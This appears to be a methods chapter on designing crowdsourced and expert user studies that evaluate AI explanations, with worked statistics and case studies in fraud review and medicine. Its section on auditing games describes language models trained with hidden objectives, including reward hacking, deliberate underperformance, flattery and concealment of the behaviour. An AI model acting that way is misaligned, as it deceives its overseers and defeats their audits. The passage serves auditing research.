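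The evidence against relying on ratings comes from HIVE, a 2022 protocol by Kim, Meister and colleagues for testing explanations of image classifiers. The study tested four explanation methods with nearly 1,000 people, including Grad-CAM heat maps and models that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers, without the class names, and had to choose the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

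Explanations made participants trust the model's predictions even when these were wrong, and did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Confidence ratings for correct predictions alone would have made all four methods look successful. The main argument for performance tasks is that participants can fail them. Ratings are still worth adding as a second measure because they take a few seconds, and they are the natural choice when the goal is to measure plausibility.

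The e-ViL benchmark (Kayser et al., 2021), for example, compared models that answer questions about images and explain their answers in sentences. Workers on Mechanical Turk first answered the question themselves, which made them look at the image, and then rated whether the explanation justified the answer on a four-point scale from yes to no. Rating each combination of model and dataset cost between $108 and $117. At that price, a team could afford to rate a finished model, but probably not every weekly version of it.

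### Choosing the items

The items should be a random sample of the inputs to which the conclusion will apply, and every condition should use the same items. A study of whether explanations help people catch errors must include enough items that the model got wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time would make only about two errors in 40 random items, so the researcher has to sample its right and wrong answers separately and say so in the report.

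Workers can also answer from what they already know instead of using the explanation. To prevent this, Lage and colleagues asked about invented aliens, since nobody has prior beliefs about what they eat. Each question was about a different alien so that participants would not carry over what they had learned, and an on-screen dictionary listed which foods counted as grains or spices. For the verification and counterfactual questions, the researchers made "yes" and "no" correct equally often. Otherwise, a participant who noticed that most answers were "yes" could have scored well without reading the rules.

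Invented domains control for what participants already know, but they are less realistic. In a study with real photographs or loan applications, researchers cannot remove that knowledge and have to estimate its effect from the group that sees no explanations.

Studies of neuron descriptions usually show workers only the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, a practice that *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) criticises. Suppose a neuron responds only to poodles. Its top images all show poodles, so workers will agree that both "dog" and "animal" fit them. They never see the greyhounds and cats that leave the neuron inactive, which would show that both descriptions are too broad.

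### Setting the number of judgements and workers

Suppose that workers without explanations predict the model correctly 60% of the time, and the researcher wants to detect an improvement to 70%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, with different people in each group, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of independent judgements in each condition, and p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means that if the explanations had no effect, the test would wrongly report one in 5% of studies. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. This gives

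n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353

The number of judgements needed rises steeply as the difference to be detected shrinks. Distinguishing 60% from 80% takes about 80 judgements per condition, while distinguishing 60% from 65% takes nearly 1,500. A study with 50 judgements per condition can detect only very large effects, so finding no effect is weak evidence that none exists.

The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, which would require a new worker for each. In practice each worker gives many judgements, and these resemble one another because some workers are more careful or more skilled than others. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in judgements that comes from differences between workers. If each worker gives m judgements, the researcher must multiply the required number by the design effect:

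design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With 20 judgements per worker and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the study needs 353 × 1.95 ≈ 689 judgements per condition, which takes 35 workers.

| Judgements per worker | ICC | Design effect | Judgements per condition | Workers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 512 | 52 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 689 | 35 |
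| 50 | 0.05 | 3.45 | 1,218 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4.80 | 1,695 | 85 |

Collecting more judgements per worker reduces the number of workers needed only up to a point. With an ICC of 0.05, each condition needs at least 353 × 0.05, or about 18, workers, however many judgements each one makes. Going from 20 to 50 judgements per worker saves only ten workers per condition, but it nearly doubles the number of judgements to pay for and leaves the remaining workers more tired by the end.

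If all 35 workers judge the same 20 photographs, collecting more judgements doesn't add to the sample of photographs, and one unusually easy picture can shift the result. Giving workers different random items from a larger pool makes the result depend less on any one item. The analysis can then use a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between workers and between items at once.

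### Recruiting, screening and paying workers

Platforms let researchers restrict a task by workers' country and past record. In their study of neuron descriptions, Oikarinen and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Such filters are free and quick, but a worker's approval rate mostly shows that earlier clients did not complain about their work.

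Testing workers on the task itself is more informative. Lage and colleagues gave every participant a tutorial and three practice questions, one of each type, then three more if they made a mistake. They excluded anyone who got neither set entirely right. They recruited 900 people, 150 for each of six experiments, and 367 (41%) remained in the analysis. At that rate, a study that needs 35 usable workers per condition would need to recruit about 86 per condition.

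The researchers say their rule removed many people who were rushing through for the money, but may also have raised accuracy by keeping only those who could already do the task. Their results therefore describe people who can learn to read decision sets in a few minutes. Screening should also happen before the main task. Dropping workers for slow answers during the experiment may remove the slowest readers of a confusing explanation and make it look better than it is. Lage and colleagues excluded six participants for taking more than five minutes on a single question, though this is unlikely to have changed the results much.

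Paying per task rewards speed, so researchers need to base the price on a realistic estimate of how long careful work takes. Oikarinen and colleagues paid $0.05 per task, plus a $0.01 fee to the platform. They estimated from their own tests that a task took about 15 seconds, which comes to $12 an hour. Each task contained 15 images, so a worker had to spend about one second per image to earn that rate. Researchers know their own interface and are likely to be faster than newcomers, so timing real workers in a pilot gives a fairer estimate.

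### Piloting and fixing the analysis

A pilot with one or two dozen workers shows whether people understand the task. In their pilot, Lage and colleagues found that participants had more trouble following the order input, explanation, output than another layout, although an AI expert might find that order natural. Participants also confused verification questions with counterfactual ones, so the researchers used a different text colour for each type. Either problem could have lowered scores for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

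The pilot also provides estimates of accuracy and the ICC for planning the main study. If workers already get 95% right without explanations, the items are too easy for explanations to help much. If they do no better than chance with explanations, the instructions may be at fault. The ICC estimate is rough, so it is safer to plan for a somewhat higher value. The final analysis should exclude the pilot data, because the researcher has used them to change the design.

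Before the main study starts, the researcher should write down the main measure, the comparison that will answer the research question, the rules for excluding workers and how many judgements to collect before stopping. Registering this plan publicly with a date lets readers check that it was written before the study began. Without a plan, a researcher who sees no effect on accuracy can test response times, then ratings, then the subgroup with a university degree, until something is significant by chance.

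Lage and colleagues made many comparisons across six experiments and three measures, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, for example, a result would need a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The correction reduces statistical power, which is a good reason to name one main comparison in advance and call the rest exploratory.

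Researchers should assign workers to conditions at random and run all conditions during the same hours, since the people online on a weekday morning may differ from those online on a Sunday night. Releasing a small first batch lets researchers catch technical faults before spending the whole budget. Stopping the study early because that batch's results look good would invalidate the 5% error rate.

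### Scoring neuron descriptions with noisy workers

The study by Oikarinen and colleagues shows how much careful design can reduce the cost of a crowdsourced study. Its task required no knowledge of neural networks. Each worker saw a description and 15 images, and selected the images that contained what the description named. The researchers then scored the description by the correlation between the workers' selections and the unit's real activations, as in automated simulation.

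Labelling every image would be far too expensive. At $0.004 per label, having three workers label each of the 50,000 test images would cost $600 for a single description. A small random sample is cheap but nearly useless, because most concepts are rare. A typical class in ImageNet, the study's photograph collection, has 50 images in the test set. A random sample of 180 test images contains 0.18 of them on average, and about five in six such samples contain none.

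The researchers instead used importance sampling, which draws informative items more often and corrects for this afterwards. They first used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to estimate which images contained the concept. They then favoured images that would contribute most to the correlation, such as those that activated the unit strongly and probably contained the concept. One draw in five came at random from the whole set, so that every image could be selected. In the final calculation, an image 50 times as likely to be drawn as in a plain random sample counted one-fiftieth as much. This method reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13.

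The saving depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated samples of 180 images for 2,048 units. For the 1,059 units whose concepts SigLIP detected almost perfectly, the estimated correlation was off by 9% on average with SigLIP-guided sampling, compared with 68% with plain random sampling. For the 217 units whose concepts it could hardly detect, both methods were off by about 27%.

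Workers' mistakes were the other difficulty. To measure them, the researchers collected nine labels for each of 600 images for ten units, using concepts that ImageNet already had correct labels for. About 23% of the workers' labels were wrong. At that rate, most positive labels for a rare concept would be false. One worker labelling all 50,000 images for a concept that appears in 50 would find about 38 of them and wrongly label nearly 11,500 others as containing it. A majority vote among three workers would still wrongly label about 6,700.

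Bayesian aggregation takes the rarity of the concept into account. Write π for the prior, the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone has voted, and η for the workers' error rate. If k of m workers say yes, and they err independently, then

P(concept present) = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ]

An earlier version of the work, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), used a prior of 0.01 and an error rate of 13%. The probability that the concept is present and all three workers vote yes is 0.01 × 0.87³ = 0.0066, and the probability that it is absent and all three vote yes by mistake is 0.99 × 0.13³ = 0.0022. Given three yes votes, the probability that the concept is present is therefore 0.0066 / (0.0066 + 0.0022) = 0.75. With two yes votes out of three, it is only 0.06, although a majority vote would accept the concept in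 both cases.

| Yes votes out of three | Majority vote | Prior 0.01, error rate 13% (2025 version) | Prior 0.05, error rate 23% (2026 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 1 | No | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The exact prior mattered little in the 2026 tests, where values between 0.02 and 0.2 all worked well. Replacing the single prior with SigLIP's estimate for each image helped more. If SigLIP gives an image a probability of 0.5, two yes votes out of three raise it to 0.77 at an error rate of 23%, while the same votes on an image with a very low SigLIP estimate leave the probability low. Oikarinen and colleagues report that Bayesian aggregation reduced the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three, and the two techniques together reduced the total cost by a factor of about 40.

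The main study collected three ratings for each of 180 images per description. At $0.004 per rating, the 540 ratings cost $2.16. The total for 1,000 unit-description pairs was $2,160, compared with about $90,000 for random sampling and majority votes. The 2025 version used two ratings for each of 90 images, which brought the cost of the same number of pairs to $720, a claimed 150-fold saving. Its 13% error rate came from a validation study of only five units, chosen for clear concepts such as "lizard". The later error rate is based on ten units, so another study can't simply adopt either rate.

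Paying workers also improved only modestly on automation. SigLIP alone gave an error about 15% higher than that of the human study. The researchers estimate that a team should rely on SigLIP if it can afford fewer than 100 ratings per description, combine SigLIP with workers if it can afford between 100 and 1,000, and use workers without SigLIP's prior if it can afford more than 1,000.

The combination may bias comparisons between explanation methods. Linear Explanations, which describes a unit by a weighted sum of concepts but was limited to a single concept in this study, came first with an average correlation of 0.21, against 0.15 for the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect. But the tested version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to find its descriptions, so a prior from the same family of models may have favoured it. With a flat prior, which leaves only the human labels to separate the methods,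 it still came first on both image models, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant on either.

### Careless workers and answers from language models

Strict entry requirements did not produce careful labels in this study, and workers agreed with one another only weakly. Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.19 for one image model and 0.27 for the other. In the validation study, workers reached 0.40, but three of the researchers reached 0.77 on a sample from the same ten units. The gap suggests that much of the noise came from the workers, though some came from the material, because one explanation method occasionally produced the description "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't name anything workers could look for in a photograph.

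Researchers usually deal with careless workers by mixing in items with known answers, repeating some items to check for consistency, and setting a minimum time. These measures are effective against people who click at random, but much less so against a worker who passes the task to a language model, because the model reads every question and follows the instructions.

In the best-known measurement of this practice, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers in 2023 to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise synthetic text that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) repeats the upper figure. The study was small, used a writing task, for which a chatbot saves the most effort, and predates systems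 that can operate a web browser. Its estimate is therefore weak evidence of how many workers would now use AI to select photographs or predict a model's answer.

A passed attention check is no longer good evidence that a participant is human. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Westwood built an automated survey respondent from a language model and gave it a consistent personal profile. It passed 99.8% of attention checks. The experiment does not measure how many participants in real studies are machines.

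Answers from a language model harm a study of explanations more than random clicking does. Random clicking pulls accuracy towards chance and makes a real effect harder to see. But if a language model does the task well, the researcher will report that people can use the explanation when the result shows only that a language model can. The data may even look cleaner than usual, since copies of one model tend to give similar answers.

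Similar answers also violate Bayesian aggregation's assumption that workers' errors are independent. Suppose three workers pass the same image to the same language model, and it returns yes each time. With the 2026 values, the formula gives a probability of 0.66. But the three votes carry only as much information as one, and a single yes vote from a source with that error rate gives a probability of only 0.15. High agreement between workers can therefore be a warning sign, particularly if they also make the same mistakes.

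In a later study, Veselovsky and colleagues found that asking workers not to use language models and making the models harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved estimated use on a summarising task from around 30%. However, summaries by workers who had been asked to abstain contained less of the essential information. Blocking copy and paste also doesn't prevent workers from using a system that reads the screen.

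Researchers can record keystrokes and mouse movements, but an automated system can imitate these too, and workers may reasonably object to the surveillance. Spoken explanations of answers, or short video calls with a few randomly chosen workers, are harder to fake but slower and less anonymous. Running a small part of the study in person or under live supervision is more robust. If supervised participants score much lower than those online, or differ less between conditions, researchers should not rely on the online result alone. This comparison cannot identify individual cheats, and with 20 or 30 supervised people it will reveal only a large discrepancy.

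It also helps to give the whole task to a few current language models before recruiting anyone. If they score no better than chance, a participant's high score is unlikely to have come from a model. If they do well, accuracy cannot distinguish people from machines, but the researcher can see which mistakes to look for in the data.

### Replacing Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026, two months before it closed. Researchers can also no longer send tasks to its workers through SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two other Amazon services for human labelling and review. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk, past clients can see their transaction history only until 28 January 2027, so anyone who needs those records for a paper or an audit will have to download them before then.

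Prolific, a platform built for academic studies, is the obvious replacement, and there was already a case for preferring it. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) ran the same survey with participants from five sources and counted how many gave usable data, judged by signs such as passing attention checks and following instructions. Each usable participant cost $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on Mechanical Turk, despite Mechanical Turk's reputation for being cheaper. However, the comparison concerned surveys and inattentive people, so it doesn't show whether Prolific avoids AI-written answers in 2026.

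A team that moves an old protocol to a new platform should remeasure the error rate on items with known answers. The validation study by Oikarinen and colleagues used 54,000 ratings, which would have cost only $216 at Mechanical Turk prices, and a rough estimate needs far fewer ratings. If workers on the new platform erred 10% of the time instead of 23%, three yes votes out of three would raise a prior of 0.05 to 0.97 instead of 0.66, so the study could use fewer ratings per image.

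## Running an expert study on the real task

An expert study measures whether an explanation improves work that people already do. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ask for a real task, real data, real users and an analysis that can isolate what the explanation contributes. Real users can be very scarce. The study by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues had three fraud analysts as participants because nobody else did that job for the company. A researcher who discovers a flaw afterwards may have no one left to recruit, so an expert study needs even more careful design than a crowdsourced one.

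### Naming the decision and the people who make it

Chen and colleagues advise researchers to agree with an explanation's users on a precise use for it before choosing a method. "Debugging" and "trust" are too broad to test. For the model that detects tennis rackets, a testable use would be checking whether it relies on one kind of object to detect another. For a decision task, the definition should name the person, the choice and the options. For example, a fraud analyst decides whether to approve, reject or escalate a payment that a model has flagged.

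The definition also determines who can take part. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions with AI advice and explanations. Lay participants were more prone to automation bias (following the machine uncritically), while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Experience can also matter within a profession, so researchers should record participants' experience and balance it across conditions.

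Recruitment can also distort the sample. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit professionals who score recordings of sleeping patients. Many refused, mainly because they feared losing their jobs to AI or giving away expert knowledge. Eight accepted and were paid 300 euros each. People who accept may be friendlier to AI than their colleagues, so a report should state how many declined and why.

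### Copying the working conditions

Participants should see real cases in realistic proportions, with the information and options they normally have. Kraft and colleagues used recordings from a sleep clinic and let participants arrange the screen as they liked. To save time, participants scored each night's recording only up to 1 a.m., but they began at the start, as they would at work.

Pressure and stakes are harder to copy. One fraud analyst told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the experiment was much less stressful than the job because there were far fewer transactions to review in the time available. Analysts also get regular feedback on their mistakes at work, which the experiment did not provide. Researchers can set a realistic time limit and remind participants of their usual targets. If a study uses past cases with known outcomes, wrong answers harm nobody, but participants also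 know that their decisions have no consequences.

### Choosing what to measure

Most studies need to measure how often participants decide correctly and how long they take. If some mistakes are more serious than others, the measure of correctness should give them more weight.

The study should also measure reliance on wrong advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is overriding it when it is right. The study should report the two separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, participants accepted correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The combined score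 improved, but there was no sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

Researchers can observe reliance directly by asking participants for a decision before showing them the advice and again afterwards. This shows how often the advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. However, people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently, so this order only suits an AI that will give second opinions in practice.

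### Three comparison conditions

An expert study needs at least three conditions: experts without AI, experts with the AI's output alone, and experts with the output and an explanation. Suppose doctors are right in 70% of cases unaided, 80% with the AI's diagnosis, and 78% when they also see an explanation. The diagnosis adds ten points and the explanation takes away two, but a study without the second condition would make the explanation appear to add eight.

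In a study by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthesiologists tried to detect the risk of low blood oxygen from records of past operations. They did better with an AI system that explained its predictions than without any AI. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the study did not test the predictions without the explanations, so the result is evidence that the system helped rather than evidence that its explanations did.

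Leaving out the unaided condition can hide the fact that experts do worse with the AI than without it. If doctors are right 75% of the time with the AI's diagnosis alone and 78% with the explanation as well, the explanation looks worthwhile. But if they would have been right 80% of the time unaided, the hospital should switch the system off.

Researchers can also compute the AI's accuracy alone on the same cases, which takes almost no extra work. If the AI does better alone than the experts do with it, an explanation could raise the experts' accuracy just by making them agree with the AI more often. Researchers can also add a placebo condition, in which experts see a meaningless explanation. If it helps as much as the real one, the benefit comes from having something to read rather than from information about the model.

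### Two studies of fraud analysts

Two studies with the same three analysts show how much a study's design can affect its results. The explanations they tested are now old, but few researchers have repeated an expert study under more realistic conditions.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with an online retailer's fraud prevention system. A model gave each payment a risk score, and analysts reviewed those with scores in an uncertain middle range. In the first stage of the experiment, the analysts saw only the transaction data. In the second they also saw the score, and in the third they saw the data, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, according to LIME or one of two attribution methods for models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. The analysts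 reviewed 200 transactions in each of the first two stages and 300 with each explanation method. The researchers chose the transactions so that half were fraudulent.

Decisions were about 25% faster with the score than with the data alone, but accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, close to chance for a balanced sample. The fall was significant only at the study's lenient 10% threshold (p = 0.08). Accuracy was higher with each kind of explanation than with the score alone, but lower than with the data alone. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain from explanations was not statistically significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant.

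For the second study, Amarasinghe and colleagues made the experiment more like the analysts' real work. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, the actual rate among reviewed payments. Analysts could escalate a suspicious case to a senior colleague, as they could at work. Each condition had 500 transactions that the analyst had not seen before. The researchers also added two placebo conditions, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

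They replaced accuracy as the main measure with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. After consulting the analysts, they set the cost of a missed fraud at three times the value of the transaction and the cost of blocking a legitimate customer at 0.8 times. Approving a legitimate transaction earns four times its value because satisfied customers return. The formula is

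regret = (3 × value of missed frauds + 0.8 × value of blocked legitimate sales) / (4 × value of all legitimate sales)

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 transactions of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. If she misses 7 frauds and blocks 10 legitimate sales, her regret is (2,100 + 800)/34,000 = 8.5%. If she misses 2 frauds and blocks 15 legitimate sales, her regret is (600 + 1,200)/34,000 = 5.3%. Her accuracy is 83% in both cases.

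| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 | Regret, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
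| With random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

This time the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy or regret, and as a group they slowed the analysts down. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. The 2022 results therefore favoured showing the score without an explanation, whereas the 2021 results had given a retailer that cared most about accuracy a reason to hide the score, or to add an explanation if it showed the score.

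Measuring regret also helps because accuracy can be misleading. An analyst who approved every transaction in the second study would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition. But if all transactions had the same value, her regret would be about 13%, worse than in any condition. The analysts themselves worked only slightly faster when they saw the score. The times for 2022 include ten minutes for each escalated case, and the share of escalated cases fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per transaction.

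Analysts' self-reports conflicted with their performance. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME, even though regret was highest with LIME (the difference was not significant). They rated the placebos as poor, but their decisions were no worse with them.

The researchers made all the changes at once, so nobody can tell which one reversed the conclusion. The artificial 50% fraud rate is a plausible cause, because analysts who are used to approving most payments will miss many frauds in a sample where half are fraudulent. The analysts had also taken part in one experiment of this kind before the second study, which may have affected the result.

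Neither study could separate the effects of the conditions from the effects of their order. All analysts saw the data alone first and the explanations last. In 2022 they also saw TreeSHAP before the other explanations and the placebos at the end, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. The results also don't rule out a small benefit. Even if all 500 judgements per condition were independent, the study could reliably detect only differences in accuracy of about seven points or more.

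### Expert studies in medicine

Medicine has many user studies, but few that could show whether an explanation helps. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases in May 2024 and found 274 papers on healthcare applications. Only 82 met their criteria. Of the rest, 84 had no study with users, 39 did not evaluate the explanation, 19 used a simulated AI, and 18 tested people without relevant knowledge, such as lay people judging breast cancer predictions. The 82 include studies with patients, so fewer than 82 involved medical experts.

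The experiment by Kraft and colleagues came closer to clinical work than most. Its eight participants marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. They scored two recordings by hand and then revised their answers with the AI's suggestions, once with explanations and once without. For two other recordings they had the AI's help from the start, again with and without explanations. The researchers could therefore compare all three conditions and test whether help is more useful from the start or after scoring by hand.

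The experts agreed more closely with the clinic's existing annotations when they used the AI than when they worked unaided. The AI had also been trained on those annotations, which gave it an advantage, so the researchers created a second standard from the participants' own unaided scoring. Explanations appeared to help most when experts used them to check finished work, where the median improvement in marking individual arousals was about 30% over AI without explanations. Using the explanations also took extra time. Seven of the eight participants said they would adopt the system with minor or no changes.

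The 30% is less certain than it sounds because each condition had its own recording, which was the same for every participant. The AI had found 95% of the annotated arousals in the recording checked with explanations, but only 85% in the one checked without them. Some of the difference between the conditions may therefore come from differences between the two patients. Participants did the four parts in random order, which guards against fatigue and practice effects but not against differences between recordings. The version with explanations also added feature attributions, confidence scores and the threshold for reporting an arousal, so any benefit may have come from the confidence scores alone.

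Small samples can leave even the direction of an effect unclear. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) compares clinicians' performance with and without a system that explains its predictions. Among eight participants from a kidney department, accuracy was ten points higher with the system, but the p-value was 0.619, so the data are compatible with substantial benefit or harm. For the three junior clinicians, accuracy was 13 points lower with the system, which is just as inconclusive. The study also had no condition with the AI's predictions alone, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that the explanations helped.

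In a larger study, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), deliberately biased AI advice with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias. Written cases are easy to send to hundreds of clinicians, so the results are much more precise than those of the sleep study. But they leave out the patient and the ward, which makes the experiment less realistic.

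### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

AI researchers can be the experts too. In an auditing game, one group trains a language model to have a hidden objective, and teams that do not know the objective try to discover it. Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, provide the explanations. The game closely resembles a real task, because companies already examine new models for unwanted behaviour.

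Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025, using a model they had trained to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how training awarded them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found this objective. This shows that skilled people can do the task, but four results are too few to show how much a tool helps, since one team's result changes the success rate by 25 percentage points. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that underperformed on purpose. Their failure is a reason to want better tools, but it doesn't show that interpretability tools are enough.

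A proper test would randomly assign comparable teams to work with or without interpretability tools and otherwise give them the same access. It would use up experts quickly, because a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the test on the same model.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built a benchmark of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and was trained further to make it less likely to disclose that behaviour. The agent investigates a model and submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It makes 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. The agent can always chat with the model, so chat alone serves as the condition without explanations.

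The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had the target model continue a wide variety of texts and requires no access to its internals. On models with the milder training against confessing, interpretability tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average if the model had learned its behaviour from written descriptions, and made almost no difference if it had learned from example conversations. They slightly lowered success on models with the stronger training.

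A tool could also reveal relevant evidence without improving the audit. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, agents hardly used a helpful tool or followed a false lead from a noisy one. These results are about AI agents, and human auditors may use the same evidence better or worse.

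The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three interpretability tools that had helped in earlier auditing games, this time on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether such a change would alter the behaviour. It predicted no better with any of the tools than it did by reading the transcript alone. Prediction is a narrower task than auditing, so the tools may still be useful to auditors, but success with planted behaviours is weak evidence of success with natural ones.

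Researchers should also check that a model shows its planted behaviour before asking experts to look for it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the benchmark's models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed, so if an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the tool may not be at fault.

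### Precision with few experts

Suppose that 20 experts per condition judge 20 cases each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 400 judgements are worth only 400/2.9 ≈ 138 independent ones. Rearranging the formula for sample size gives the smallest difference that the study has an 80% chance of detecting, for accuracies between 60% and 70%:

difference = √(7.84 × 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 138) ≈ 0.16

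The explanation would have to raise accuracy by about 16 percentage points for the study to detect the improvement reliably. Many hospitals would be glad to have a ten-point improvement, but the study would miss one more than half the time. With three conditions, the study would need 60 experts even to detect a 16-point improvement.

| Experts per condition | Cases each | Equivalent independent judgements | Detectable difference |
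|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 55 | 25 points |
| 20 | 20 | 138 | 16 points |
| 20 | 100 | 183 | 14 points |
| 40 | 10 | 211 | 13 points |
| 40 | 20 | 276 | 11 points |
| 207 | 20 | 1,428 | 5 points |

As with crowd workers, adding participants helps more than adding cases for each one, although every extra expert needs recruiting and training.

Reliance on wrong advice is harder still to measure, because only the cases where the AI errs count. If the AI is wrong in 5 of the 20 cases, 20 experts provide 100 relevant judgements per condition, equivalent to about 71 independent ones. The smallest detectable difference is then about 22 percentage points.

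### Getting more from the same experts

The most effective remedy is usually to have every expert work in every condition. The study then compares each expert with himself or herself, so differences in skill largely cancel out. In the example, if 20 experts judged 20 cases in each of two conditions, the detectable difference would fall from 16 points to about 9, with half as many experts in total but twice the work for each. If they judged only ten cases per condition, keeping each expert's workload unchanged, the detectable difference would be about 13 points. These figures assume that the explanation helps every expert equally, so the real gain will be somewhat smaller.

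The cost is that experts learn as they go. They get used to the interface, tire, and discover where the AI tends to fail. They also cannot judge the same case twice without remembering it, so each condition needs its own cases. The researcher can deal with much of this by rotating both the order of the conditions and the sets of cases:

| Group of experts | First session | Second session | Third session |
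|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI, cases A | AI alone, cases B | AI with explanation, cases C |
| 2 | AI alone, cases C | AI with explanation, cases A | No AI, cases B |
| 3 | AI with explanation, cases B | No AI, cases C | AI alone, cases A |

Every condition appears once in each session and once with each set of cases, so neither practice nor an easy set favours any one condition. This design would have removed the link between condition and recording in the sleep study. With only three experts, as in the fraud studies, each group would be one person, but that would still be better than a fixed order.

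Rotating the order of conditions does not remove the effect of what experts learn along the way. An expert who has learned from explanations that the AI overlooks a certain sign will still know this when working without them, which makes the condition without explanations look better. Running that condition first for everyone avoids this problem but brings back the effect of practice. Comparing the groups on their first session alone is a useful check, although the result will be much less precise.

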